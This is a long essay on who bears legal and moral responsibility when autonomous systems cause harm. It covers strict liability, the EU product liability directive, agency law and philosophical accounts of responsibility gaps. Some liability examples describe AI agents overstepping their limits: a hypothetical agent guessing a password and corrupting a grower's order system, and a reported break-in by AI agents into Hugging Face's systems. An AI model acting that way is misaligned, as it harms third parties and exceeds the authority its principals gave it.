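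Steven Shavell also set out an economic argument for strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under negligence law, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it will run a robot whenever the robot makes a profit. If the company has to pay for all the harm, it will run the robot only when the profit exceeds the harm. Suppose a robot earns €800 a year and causes €1,000 of injuries despite reasonable care. Under negligence law, the company keeps the €800, and the city is €200 a year worse off overall. Under strict liability, the company would have to make the robot safer or withdraw it to avoid a loss.

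This advantage is greater for machines that learn in use. A court may struggle to decide what reasonable care required with such a machine, but it can count the injuries. The pedestrian can also get his money without anyone questioning Amira about her reaction time. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) describes liability without fault as "the sole means of adequately addressing the problem of fair apportionment of risk" in modern production.

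### One broken wrist, four claims

The pedestrian could bring several kinds of claim, against different defendants and with different things to prove.

| Claim | Who pays | What he must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless: Amira, her employer or the provider | Someone who owed him care failed to take it, and this injured him |
| Vicarious liability | Amira's employer | Amira was careless while doing her job |
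| Product liability | The robot's maker, or the maker of a faulty component | The robot was defective, and the defect injured him |
| Strict liability for an activity | The company that operates the robots | The robot injured him |

An employer can be vicariously liable without being at fault, but only if the employee was at fault. If a court finds that Amira, who had one second's warning, did nothing wrong, her employer is not vicariously liable. The claim is strongest when an overseer had time to act but did not, so it is a poor remedy for accidents that no overseer could have stopped.

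Product liability focuses on the machine rather than on people's conduct. The pedestrian need not show that any engineer was careless, but he must show a defect, and a machine can cause harm while working properly. Custers and colleagues mention an autonomous drone that lands itself to avoid a passenger aircraft. If it damages something on the ground, its maker can say that it did what it should have done. American courts often judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, points out in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that this test is closer to negligence than to strict liability.

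Strict liability for an activity would suit the pedestrian best. German law makes the keeper of a motor vehicle pay for injuries that arise from its operation, with few exceptions, even if the driver did nothing wrong. This rule would help him only if a delivery robot counted as a motor vehicle, or if lawmakers wrote a similar rule for robots. American law on animals is a weaker model, which Mukherjee and Chang (2026) cite as a parallel in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*. The keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable if she knows or has reason to know that it is abnormally dangerous. Applied to robots, that rule would bring back the knowledge condition, since the company could say it had never seen this robot take the shortcut.

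### The new European rules on defective products

The European directive is the most detailed attempt so far to fit product liability to software. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. If the provider sold Amira's robot in 2027, the new directive would cover it.

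Under the European Union's directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the victim can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the Union. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

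A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This addresses Matthias's example of the galloping robot pet almost directly. The injured child's parents would not have to show that anyone could have predicted the gallop, but they would still have to show that the robot was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

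The directive also limits how far manufacturers can reduce their liability by blaming the human. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, and the preamble gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A long list of warnings cannot make a defective product safe. If a third party's mistake contributed to the injury, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, so the provider could not pay less by arguing that Amira should have been watching. It could pay less if the pedestrian had been careless. That exception matters for people who supervise their own machines, such as the owner of a partly automated car, because the overseer may also be the victim.

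Under the old rules, the provider could have escaped liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. The directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates and machine learning, or from a missing safety update. It treats a manufacturer as keeping control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, which may be years. This holds even if the manufacturer isn't monitoring the robot and doesn't know that the robot's behaviour has changed.

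The pedestrian has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but he gets help with the evidence:

- Once he has presented enough to make his claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as the route logs, and to present it in an understandable form.
- If the provider refuses, the court presumes a defect. It does the same if the robot obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. A robot without legally required logging would break such a rule.
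- If the robot was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
- If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, he need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. He doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

The provider may rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that no one, not just the provider itself, could have discovered the defect given the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Member states may remove this defence, within limits. The defence looks weak for a robot that takes an unwanted shortcut, since engineers have long known that learning systems do this.

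These rules still leave out several people. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and lost private data, but not purely financial loss, so it does not help Leila with her rent arrears. It does not make a company liable merely for operating robots, so Amira's employer would not have to pay under the directive for giving her six robots, unless it had substantially modified them or put its own name on them as their manufacturer. Only human beings can claim, so a business cannot claim for damage that a rogue AI agent does to its systems. A developer can also escape liability by showing that it had not put the product on the market or into service, as it might say of a model still being tested.

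The proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025, would have filled only part of this gap, because it would not have made anyone liable without fault. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about reviving it. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

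The argument about testing is a response to events that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, says several members of parliament think such incidents have exposed gaps in the law that leave European people and businesses without full protection. Van Sparrentak has the stronger argument on testing, because fines under the AI Act go to the state and Hugging Face, as a company, could not claim under the product liability directive.

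### Taking away an excuse in California and Britain

California has made a narrower change with AB 316, which its governor signed in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the plaintiff's harm autonomously.

AB 316 stops defendants from using Matthias's argument as a defense, but it does not create strict liability. The pedestrian would still have to prove negligence or a defect, and the defendant could still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else. A provider barred from saying "the robot decided to take the shortcut" might instead say that no reasonable engineer would have foreseen the shortcut, which is much the same argument in a form the law allows. The bill's main value is that it stops defendants from blaming the machine without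 offering any further argument.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat, whom it calls the "user-in-charge", while an authorised car is driving itself. Prosecutors cannot charge her with offences that arise from the way the car drives. She must still be fit to take over, and must do so if the car asks and gives her enough time. She also keeps duties unrelated to steering, such as insuring the car. Jacinta, whose self-driving car handed her control too late to avoid a child, would have a strong defence under this rule.

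The driving duties move to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer. Regulators can fine it or suspend its authorisation if its cars stop meeting the safety standard. The company commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information they require, and the penalty rises if someone is killed or seriously injured as a result.

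Compensation is handled separately, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, so an injured child's family would not have to sue a software company first. Parliament passed the 2024 Act in May of that year, but drivers cannot count on the immunity yet, because in 2025 the government said it was aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027.

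### Software agents and the people they act for

AI agents that send messages and spend money raise the question of who is responsible for what an assistant does. Agency law addresses this question for human assistants. A *principal* gives an *agent* authority to act for her, and the agent's acts within that authority bind her. Acts outside it may also bind her if she led others to believe the agent had authority. If the agent is also her employee and wrongs someone in the course of the work, she is usually liable.

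Software cannot be an agent under this scheme, because the law requires an agent to be a person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which judges often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. That is usually enough for contracts, since American electronic commerce statutes let a person's software make deals that bind her even if she never reviewed them.

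Companies have had little success arguing that software is a separate actor. In a 2024 case before a Canadian tribunal, Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. It did not need a new theory of AI, because a company is responsible for the information on its website.

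Liability is harder to establish when an AI agent harms a stranger. Suppose Ines, a florist, tells an agent to find cheaper tulips. The agent finds that a grower keeps its prices behind a password, guesses the password and corrupts the grower's order system. If the law treats the agent as merely her tool, the grower must prove that Ines was careless, and asking for cheaper tulips isn't careless. If a human employee had done this while looking for prices, a court might well have made Ines pay, so the grower is worse off because she used software.

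In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggest that courts judge the software's conduct by an objective standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done in its place, and hold the people and companies behind it responsible. Breaking into the grower's system would fail that standard, whatever the software "intended". It is harder to decide whether Ines or the developer should pay, because Ines benefited from the agent but could not have inspected or retrained it.

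In *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Wu (2026) reports that US Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Lawmakers could go further and make developers liable for any harm their models do to third parties, intended or not. The grower could then recover damages from the company that trained the agent and would not need to sue Ines.

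Two Democrats and a Republican have also produced a discussion draft of a SAFE AI Act, after releasing an outline on 19 November 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promises civil penalties for violations and describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). But civil penalties normally go to the government, so they would not repay the grower. The White House wants lawsuits rather than new regulations to keep AI safe, although experts doubt that American law covers rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability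 push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Relying on lawsuits works badly if people like the grower have no one they can successfully sue.

### From the overseer to the people behind the system

A rule that makes companies pay can fail if they can defend themselves by blaming the human overseer. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that American law gives them many ways to do this. Some systems need a human to work at all, and others have one to catch errors, but companies can also use a human as a "liability shield". Manufacturers sued over defective products have long been able to argue that the user made a mistake. If the user's job is to supervise the AI, almost any failure of the AI can look like the user's mistake. In the few American states that still apply contributory negligence, an injured user who was even slightly at fault may recover no damages.

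Tschider wants to move liability to "humans outside the loop", the people who choose the data, design the system, test it and review how it performs. Their decisions determine whether the system is safe, and they have time to think about them. Tschider proposes a statute that would give a regulator authority over design, testing, governance and later reviews, and would let injured people sue. The proposal resembles the duties that the EU AI Act places on providers and deployers, but adds a private claim for damages, which the Act lacks. In the case of Amira's robot, the court would examine how the provider tested learned routes and would have little reason to consider what Amira was looking at.

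Several organisations outside the loop often contribute to the same harm. Custers and colleagues warn that they may all escape liability by blaming one another, or by each relying on whichever area of law suits it best. They propose shared liability, with each party liable in proportion to its part in the harm. The law could presume that every party owed a duty of care unless that party proved otherwise. A party's duty could also be limited. For example, an operator that can't rewrite the software might still have to warn the provider that robots are cutting across car-park entrances.

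This would cover Amira's employer, which the European directive leaves out. But if "every party" includes individual users, it would also cover Amira, who as a supervisor could hardly prove that she owed nobody any care. Lawmakers who adopt the presumption would need to limit it to organisations.

Proportional shares can also leave a victim undercompensated. Suppose the pedestrian's losses come to €20,000, and a court finds the robot's maker 70% responsible and a sensor supplier 30%. If the maker is bankrupt, the pedestrian gets only €6,000. The European Union's directive instead holds the companies jointly and severally liable, so he can collect all €20,000 from the supplier and leave the supplier to pursue the maker. That is harsh on the supplier, but it is better able than the pedestrian to check its business partners and buy insurance.

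Mukherjee and Chang doubt that anyone can always work out the shares, because modern agents adapt to their users so closely that the human's and the machine's contributions may be impossible to separate. In such cases they would stop looking for the cause and use strict or no-fault schemes that place the cost on the enterprise, with rules that vary by industry. The pedestrian would need to show only that the enterprise's robot had hit him, not whether the shortcut came from the factory settings or from months of deliveries under Amira.

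### When the defendant is a state

Crootof applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in her proposal for "war torts". She compares these weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, whose accidents encouraged courts to develop modern tort law. Her 2016 article *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* observes that a weapon may sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. A criminal court then has no one to convict, but the state that used the weapon could still owe compensation for a serious violation of the laws of war.

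That version may not cover the colonel's strike on the farm lorry, which may have broken no law. Crootof's *War Torts* (2022) extends the idea to civilian harm from lawful acts in armed conflict. The driver's widow could then claim because the weapon had killed her husband, without having to prove that anyone broke the law.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) explains that a state is responsible for what its own forces do, whether a person or a machine carried out the act, so deciding which state pays is usually easy. A 1972 convention provides a precedent outside war, making a state that launches a space object absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million.

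Satellites rarely fall on people, but armies harm civilians in every war. States that fight often would therefore pay the most under a strict liability scheme and have the least reason to join it. Some armies already make small voluntary payments to bereaved families without admitting liability. Strict liability would give these families a right to compensation, but they would need a court or claims commission to enforce it, and no state has yet agreed to create one for war torts.

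### Insurance, contracts and useful machines

A company that expects to pay for accidents will buy insurance, and critics worry that it will then leave its practices unchanged. Whether it does depends largely on how the insurer sets the premium. If the premium rises when one person supervises six robots, the company has a reason to hire a second supervisor. If insurers have too little data to distinguish between companies and charge them all the same, careful companies subsidise careless ones. Even then, compulsory insurance pays an injured pedestrian if the company goes bankrupt.

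Liability gives firms a weaker incentive to prevent very large harms. Suppose a firm with €50 million in assets runs a 1% risk of causing €1 billion of damage. The expected harm is €10 million, but the firm cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only €500,000, which gives it far too little reason to spend money on prevention. Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, accepts that liability does little to make managers guard against catastrophes, and suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's. Regulators would still need other powers to prevent such harms.

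Contracts can also move the cost back to the person least able to refuse, though they can't bind someone who never signed them, such as the pedestrian. Tschider describes terms that limit a company's liability and make consumers responsible for supervising systems they don't understand. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses from its AI agent. The European directive forbids such terms between a liable company and the injured person, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help these customers.

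Ball fears that tort liability could bring software innovation to a halt, and he sees contracts as part of the answer. He imagines AI systems negotiating contracts that divide the risk of each use between developer and customer. In return, developers would be immune from tort claims. The contracts could include payments to injured bystanders, and lawmakers could set minimum terms. But bystanders take no part in the negotiation, and both parties save money by promising them less. Bystanders' protection would therefore depend almost entirely on the minimum terms, which would then amount to a liability rule.

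Strict liability can also discourage the use of beneficial machines, as Custers and colleagues concede about their own proposal. The danger is greatest when owners of a new technology must pay for all the harm it causes but owners of the old one do not. Suppose a delivery van causes €1,500 of injuries a year, of which courts attribute €600 to negligence, while a robot doing the same work causes €1,000. If the van's owner pays only for negligence and the robot's owner pays for everything, a company saves €400 a year by choosing the van, which causes €500 more harm. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the same rule to both, as German law largely does for cars with and without a human driver.

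### Payment without blame

Even a generous payment may leave a victim dissatisfied. John Danaher (2016) argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that people who suffer a serious wrong tend to look for someone who deserves punishment, and that they will find fewer such people as robots cause more harm. A robot is not a fit subject for punishment, and its makers and users may lack the guilty state of mind that would justify punishing them. Strict liability can fill a gap in compensation but not this gap in punishment, because being legally required to pay does not make someone deserve punishment.

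Danaher worries that the public will then punish a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law. He also notes that people who think punishment is overused may welcome the change. Whether the gap is a loss depends partly on what victims want. Some want an apology or an explanation more than a conviction, and two philosophers have argued that people can owe or offer these even when they are not to blame.

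Trystan Goetze (2022) defends a moral counterpart of vicarious liability in *Mind the Gap*. A parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window may apologise and pay for the glass even though she did nothing wrong, because the child's conduct is bound up with her own life. Goetze calls this connection moral entanglement. He argues that computing professionals have it with the systems they build, and so should take responsibility for the harm those systems do, even if nobody could have predicted it. The comparison is weaker for large projects, where an engineer may have written a fraction of the software and left the company years ago.

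In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener asks whether a person could take responsibility just by saying so, as she can give consent. He rejects Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check", under which a commander accepts blame and punishment in advance. He argues that people can instead make themselves answerable, before or after the harm, which gives others a right to demand an explanation from them.

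The head of the delivery company could visit the pedestrian and tell him that she will answer for what the robot did. She would not be admitting fault, but he could then ask her why one person was watching six robots, and she would owe him a proper reply. Kiener's proposal depends on somebody volunteering, and company lawyers often advise against it because a court might treat the apology as an admission. Under English law, an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence. Strict liability also makes the visit easier, because a company that must pay whether or not it was careless has less to lose by explaining what happened.

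## Whether there is a responsibility gap at all

Strict liability and voluntary apologies are ways of coping when nobody deserves blame, but some philosophers think there is little to cope with. In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman distinguishes those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist from those who accept that they exist but are not very concerned. Both groups think Matthias overstated the problem.

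### When a machine's autonomy would excuse anyone

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, holds that a gap opens only if it would be unfair to blame anyone for what the system did and the system's autonomy is the reason. He imagines an engineer who sends out a highly autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate or reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could neither control nor predict what it would do, but she is plainly to blame because she took no care. She would be even more to blame if she had known the risk was high or had wanted to hurt people.

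A gap can therefore open only if everyone involved took due care and meant no harm. Königs challenges believers in the gap to describe conduct that would deserve blame if it led an ordinary machine to cause harm, but not if it led an autonomous one to. He thinks nobody has done so.

His argument removes many supposed gaps. If the provider of Amira's delivery robot never tested the routes it learned, the provider was careless, and the robot's autonomy is no excuse. But an ordinary machine may be the wrong comparison. Sparrow's imaginary aircraft bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and a human pilot who did that would be a war criminal. A believer in the gap can say that the machine has taken over an act for which a person would have been to blame. Königs objects that a definition along these lines is too vague, since one can always imagine a human who did the same thing and had an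 excuse. It seems one could fix that by specifying a competent pilot with the same information as the aircraft. A gap would then remain in some cases where everyone took care, though far fewer than Matthias had in mind.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that commanders keep control even in those cases. On his account, a commander has control over an outcome if it would occur in all relevantly similar situations where she gave the order, and in none where she did not. She must also have had a real alternative, such as keeping the weapon on the ground to avoid the risk. In his example, a killer who leaves it to chance which of two people will die is responsible for the death even if he hoped the other would die. By the same reasoning, the colonel whose drone destroyed a farm lorry can't excuse herself by saying that the drone chose the target.

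Whether Himmelreich's argument shows that the colonel had control depends on how often the drone makes the mistake. If it attacks some farm vehicle on nearly every flight over the valley, she controls whether a farmer comes under attack. If it makes that mistake once in a thousand flights, most of the similar situations in which she gives the order contain no such attack, and the test does not establish that she had control. Because Himmelreich also sets the knowledge condition aside, his argument is a better answer to Sparrow, who worried about control, than to Matthias, who also worried about prediction.

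Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, thinks the search for a gap is confused. Danaher (2022) summarises the reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If responsibility traces back to people, others can hold them responsible. If it traces back to nobody, and the machine is not a fitting target either, then the demand for a culprit was mistaken. For example, a family whose house burns down after a lightning strike may want someone to blame, but the absence of a culprit does not create a responsibility gap. Tigard also describes responsibility as "a dynamic and flexible process" that can extend to new technologies, and he is open to attributing some kinds of responsibility to some machines.

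*Find the Gap* (2024) agrees that people manage to hold one another responsible despite routine gaps in knowledge and control, but objects that Tigard never clearly explains what justifies these practices. Without a justification, a flexible practice could stretch far enough to blame Amira for failing to react within one second. *Find the Gap* borrows one from the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who argue that holding people responsible helps them become more responsible. Blaming Amira would not have that effect, since no supervisor could learn to react in time, but blaming her manager might change how many robots the next supervisor has to watch.

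### Tolerating blameless harm, or welcoming it

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the crucial question about autonomous weapons is whether they redistribute risk fairly, and that responsibility is secondary. In their view, makers and users who ignore a proper safety standard are to blame. If everyone has met the standard and the risk was fairly set, any remaining harm can be permissible even though nobody is to blame for it. They infer that the public has a duty to regulate how companies design and make these weapons.

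Their test requires more than a lower death toll. Suppose an army's drones save forty of its own soldiers but kill ten more farmers than piloted aircraft would have. Fewer people die in total, but the drones protect the soldiers by putting the farmers at greater risk, which the farmers could reasonably call unfair. If another country's government set the standard, the farmers would also have had no say in it. This kind of fairness requires an institution that represents the people at risk, which rarely exists in war.

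Königs considers the worries that responsibility gaps would encourage harmful behaviour and make wars unjust. The first worry is weaker on his own narrower account of the problem, because careless people can still be blamed. He also separates blame from a moral duty to compensate. In practice, though, a company may escape blame because outsiders can't prove it was careless, which gives it much the same incentive as a real gap would.

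Danaher goes further and argues that people should welcome some responsibility gaps. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and every option leaves one of them unmet, as when a doctor has two dying patients and one ventilator. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, he compares moral conflicts to conflicts between desires rather than between beliefs. Someone who finds out that a belief is false drops it, but someone who spends the summer in Aruba instead of New York may go on wishing she had seen New York. Similarly, the doctor goes on feeling that she failed the patient she didn't save.

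People facing a tragic choice can pretend that it isn't tragic, accept responsibility and live with the guilt, or hand the choice to somebody else. Handing it over moves the distress to another person, such as the moderators who look at traumatic images so that Facebook's users don't have to. Software doesn't suffer, so a hospital could let it allocate ventilators, but the doctors would feel relief only if nobody then traced the decision back to them. Danaher restricts the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose their moral skills.

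The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that managers who delegate an allocation are as responsible for it as they would have been had they made it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating is a separate decision, which can be blameless even when every possible allocation would wrong someone. Two farmers who send a land dispute to an arbitrator, for example, aren't responsible for where she draws the boundary. But the farmers agreed to the arbitration and could ask the arbitrator for her reasons, whereas the patients' families never agreed to the delegation. Danaher even thinks an opaque system is sometimes preferable, because a formula that spells out the trade-offs can put the burden of choice back on people. An opaque system, however, would leave the families without an explanation as well as without anyone to hold responsible.

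Organisations would also have a motive to call ordinary mistakes tragic. The city that stopped Leila's housing benefit could call this a tragic choice forced by its limited budget, even though its software had simply counted her wages twice. Danaher wants open discussion of whether a choice is really tragic before anyone delegates it, and suggests social insurance funds to compensate people for serious unexpected harm. His proposal gives up blame in these cases, and does much less for people who want an explanation of the software's decision against them.

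### A gap in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case where an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed. On their working assumption, machines can't respond to moral reasons, so blame doesn't fit what machines do. Any harm is then either an accident or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who can be blamed for their earlier choices, as a drunk driver can.

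They think the real problem is a *control gap*, a mismatch between what an agent can cause and the moral control it ought to have or imitate. Amira's robot can break a wrist, but it cannot recognise that a pedestrian's safety matters more than a faster route. It has this defect on every trip, even when nobody gets hurt. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, had already proposed that the standard should be a morally acceptable level of risk.

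A regulator can therefore find a control gap before the robots go out, rather than wait for an injury and then look for a culprit. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose a duty to close such gaps and describe four ways to do it: making the agent capable of moral judgement, giving people meaningful control, engineering for safety, and social control. For the robots, the quickest remedy might be a speed limit near car-park entrances, which can be set without settling who would be to blame for an accident. A regulator could also let a machine operate once its risk was low enough, whereas Sparrow's argument would rule out autonomous weapons even if they were safer than soldiers.

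Someone must still have the duty. If the provider, the delivery company and the city each assume that another will set the speed limit, the control gap remains, and after the accident the pedestrian still doesn't know whom to hold responsible. Veluwenkamp has since suggested, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The second term at least makes clear that the fault can exist before anyone is hurt.

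### Whether shared responsibility leaves anyone answerable

Another reply is that the people involved share responsibility. Miller (2025) applies this to lethal autonomous weapons that keep learning. He accepts that there may be a gap in law or regulation but denies that there is a moral one. He argues that politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable are responsible for the unjust harm that follows from deploying it. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

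Miller relies on a precautionary principle. Officers already have a duty not to target civilians, and they should not use a weapon that nobody understands well enough to know whether using it would violate that duty. If they use it anyway, they take responsibility for the risk. He would prohibit weapons with no human supervision but might allow some that a person watches and can stop. The case for a weapon is stronger if it cannot learn during a mission, carries a small charge over a short distance, and operates where civilians left long ago.

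This account makes it hard for the people who fielded the colonel's drone to claim that nobody was responsible. It helps the lorry driver's widow less, because they might all owe her an explanation and she might still never get one. The colonel could send her to the testers, the testers could say that the ministry accepted the results, and the ministry could blame the manufacturer.

Roles can solve part of this problem. Miller stresses that institutions give people moral duties they would not otherwise have, and officials can write those duties down before a weapon is used. Baum and colleagues usefully divide them by distinguishing failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, each of which suggests a different place to look for responsibility. In the colonel's case, an officer may have described rocket launchers badly, engineers may have turned a good description into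 bad software, the drone may have departed from its instructions, or somebody may have ignored errors on earlier flights. Whichever of these occurred, the army could name one office that must reply to the widow. Without such an office and records of who did what, shared responsibility becomes the problem of many hands.

### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue for the opposite view. They present a theorem on which no acceptable division of responsibility exists for some groups of people and AI agents. An acceptable division has to satisfy four axioms:

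- **Attributability.** Only those who helped to cause an outcome get a share of responsibility for it.
- **Foreseeability.** Nobody's share exceeds the probability of that type of outcome, given what she did and what she knew.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one share is more than trivial.
- **Completeness.** The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem concerns groups with a feedback loop between people and AI agents. For example, a trader might adjust her orders to two trading agents, which in turn adjust to her. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that such a loop produces some outcomes that only its members causally affect. Attributability then rules out holding anyone else responsible for those outcomes.

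They measure each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers. One is the proportion of its actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve. The other is the proportion of the information in its beliefs that the supervisor does not share. The lowest product among the AI agents in the loop is Λ, which lies between 0 and 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga then derive a limit on foresight: no member of the loop, human or machine, can give the outcome a probability above 1 − Λ. Under the foreseeability axiom, a loop with *n* members can therefore carry a total responsibility of at most

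*n* × (1 − Λ)

Completeness requires the members' shares of responsibility to total 1, which is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of members in the loop. This threshold, called the "accountability horizon", is about 0.667 for a loop of three. If Λ is 0.7, each of the three can carry at most 30%, which leaves 10% of the responsibility unassigned. An invented trading firm in the paper has a Λ of 0.621, so its members can together carry up to 113.7%, slightly more than the 100% required. The contradiction does not depend on the non-vacuity axiom. More auditing would remove the contradiction only if it made the agents less autonomous or easier to predict.

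Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated groups, and the results matched. They describe this as a check of the model's consistency, not as evidence about real systems.

Of the axioms, lawyers and philosophers have most reason to reject foreseeability. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills him. The man could foresee the death with a probability of one in six, so the axiom limits him to a sixth of the responsibility. Nobody else contributed, so nobody bears the other five-sixths, even though the case involves no AI and no feedback loop. Any court would hold him fully responsible. Foreseeability helps to decide whether someone is responsible for an outcome, but it doesn't limit their share to the probability they could foresee. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite theories of proportional liability in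 support, but those theories use a different probability, the chance that this defendant caused the harm. Below their threshold, Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid the revolver problem only by assuming that the members' foresight adds up to at least 100%.

The paper's limit on foresight is also doubtful. A compliance officer may be unable to predict any individual trade and still be 95% sure that the agents will break a trading limit this year. One formula in the paper's appendix allows for this by including the overall probability of the outcome, but the final limit on foresight leaves that term out.

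Philosophers who think of responsibility as blame would probably give up completeness too, because blame is not a fixed quantity to share out. Two people who push a man off a cliff together may each be fully to blame, and nobody is to blame if a sound branch breaks in a freak storm. Completeness makes more sense for a hospital bill, which someone has to pay in full. But lawyers who want the bill paid can drop foreseeability through strict liability, and they can also make each defendant liable for the whole amount.

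Attributability is reasonable, but the model applies it too narrowly. The bank directors' decision to let the agents trade was a cause of the losses, but the model leaves it out because it treats the group and its connections as fixed. Even within the model, an outsider whose decisions feed into the loop can affect its output, which the proof doesn't account for. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility result no longer holds if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome.

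The threshold also has strange consequences. It rises from 0.5 for a loop of two to 0.9 for a loop of ten, so accountability appears to get easier as more participants join, although experience with bureaucracies suggests the reverse. In a loop of one doctor and two AI systems with equal foresight, all four axioms could hold with a third of the responsibility assigned to the doctor and the rest to the software, which an injured patient could not hold to account.

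The theorem does show one real conflict. If people are responsible strictly for what they could foresee, and machines are allowed to become less predictable, some responsibility will go unassigned. Königs could accept that calmly, since for him the open question is whether such a gap would be bad.

### Blame, answers and repair

Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, connect the dispute to an older one about how much "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and guilt, matter to responsibility. The connection is clearest when nobody was careless. Suppose the provider had tested the routes that Amira's robot learned, the manager had given her two robots instead of six, and she had been watching the right screen, but the robot still knocked the pedestrian down because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found.

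If responsibility means deserving resentment, nobody is responsible here. Sparrow would find that intolerable if the robot were a weapon and the pedestrian had died. Tigard would say that resentment has no proper target in this case, so there is no responsibility gap. They disagree about whether someone must be to blame for a serious harm, and more facts about the robot would not settle that.

If responsibility means a duty to answer, the manager can be responsible without being at fault. The pedestrian can ask her how many injuries the company expected when it put robots on that street, and why it thought that number was acceptable. If nobody worked this out, she has no answer, and the company was careless after all.

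If responsibility means a duty to repair the harm, the pedestrian needs a solvent payer and a rule that makes it pay. A strict liability statute or the kind of insurance fund Danaher suggests could provide both. The fund might pay him within weeks, without his ever meeting anyone from the company.

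## Whether human overseers can exercise the control expected of them

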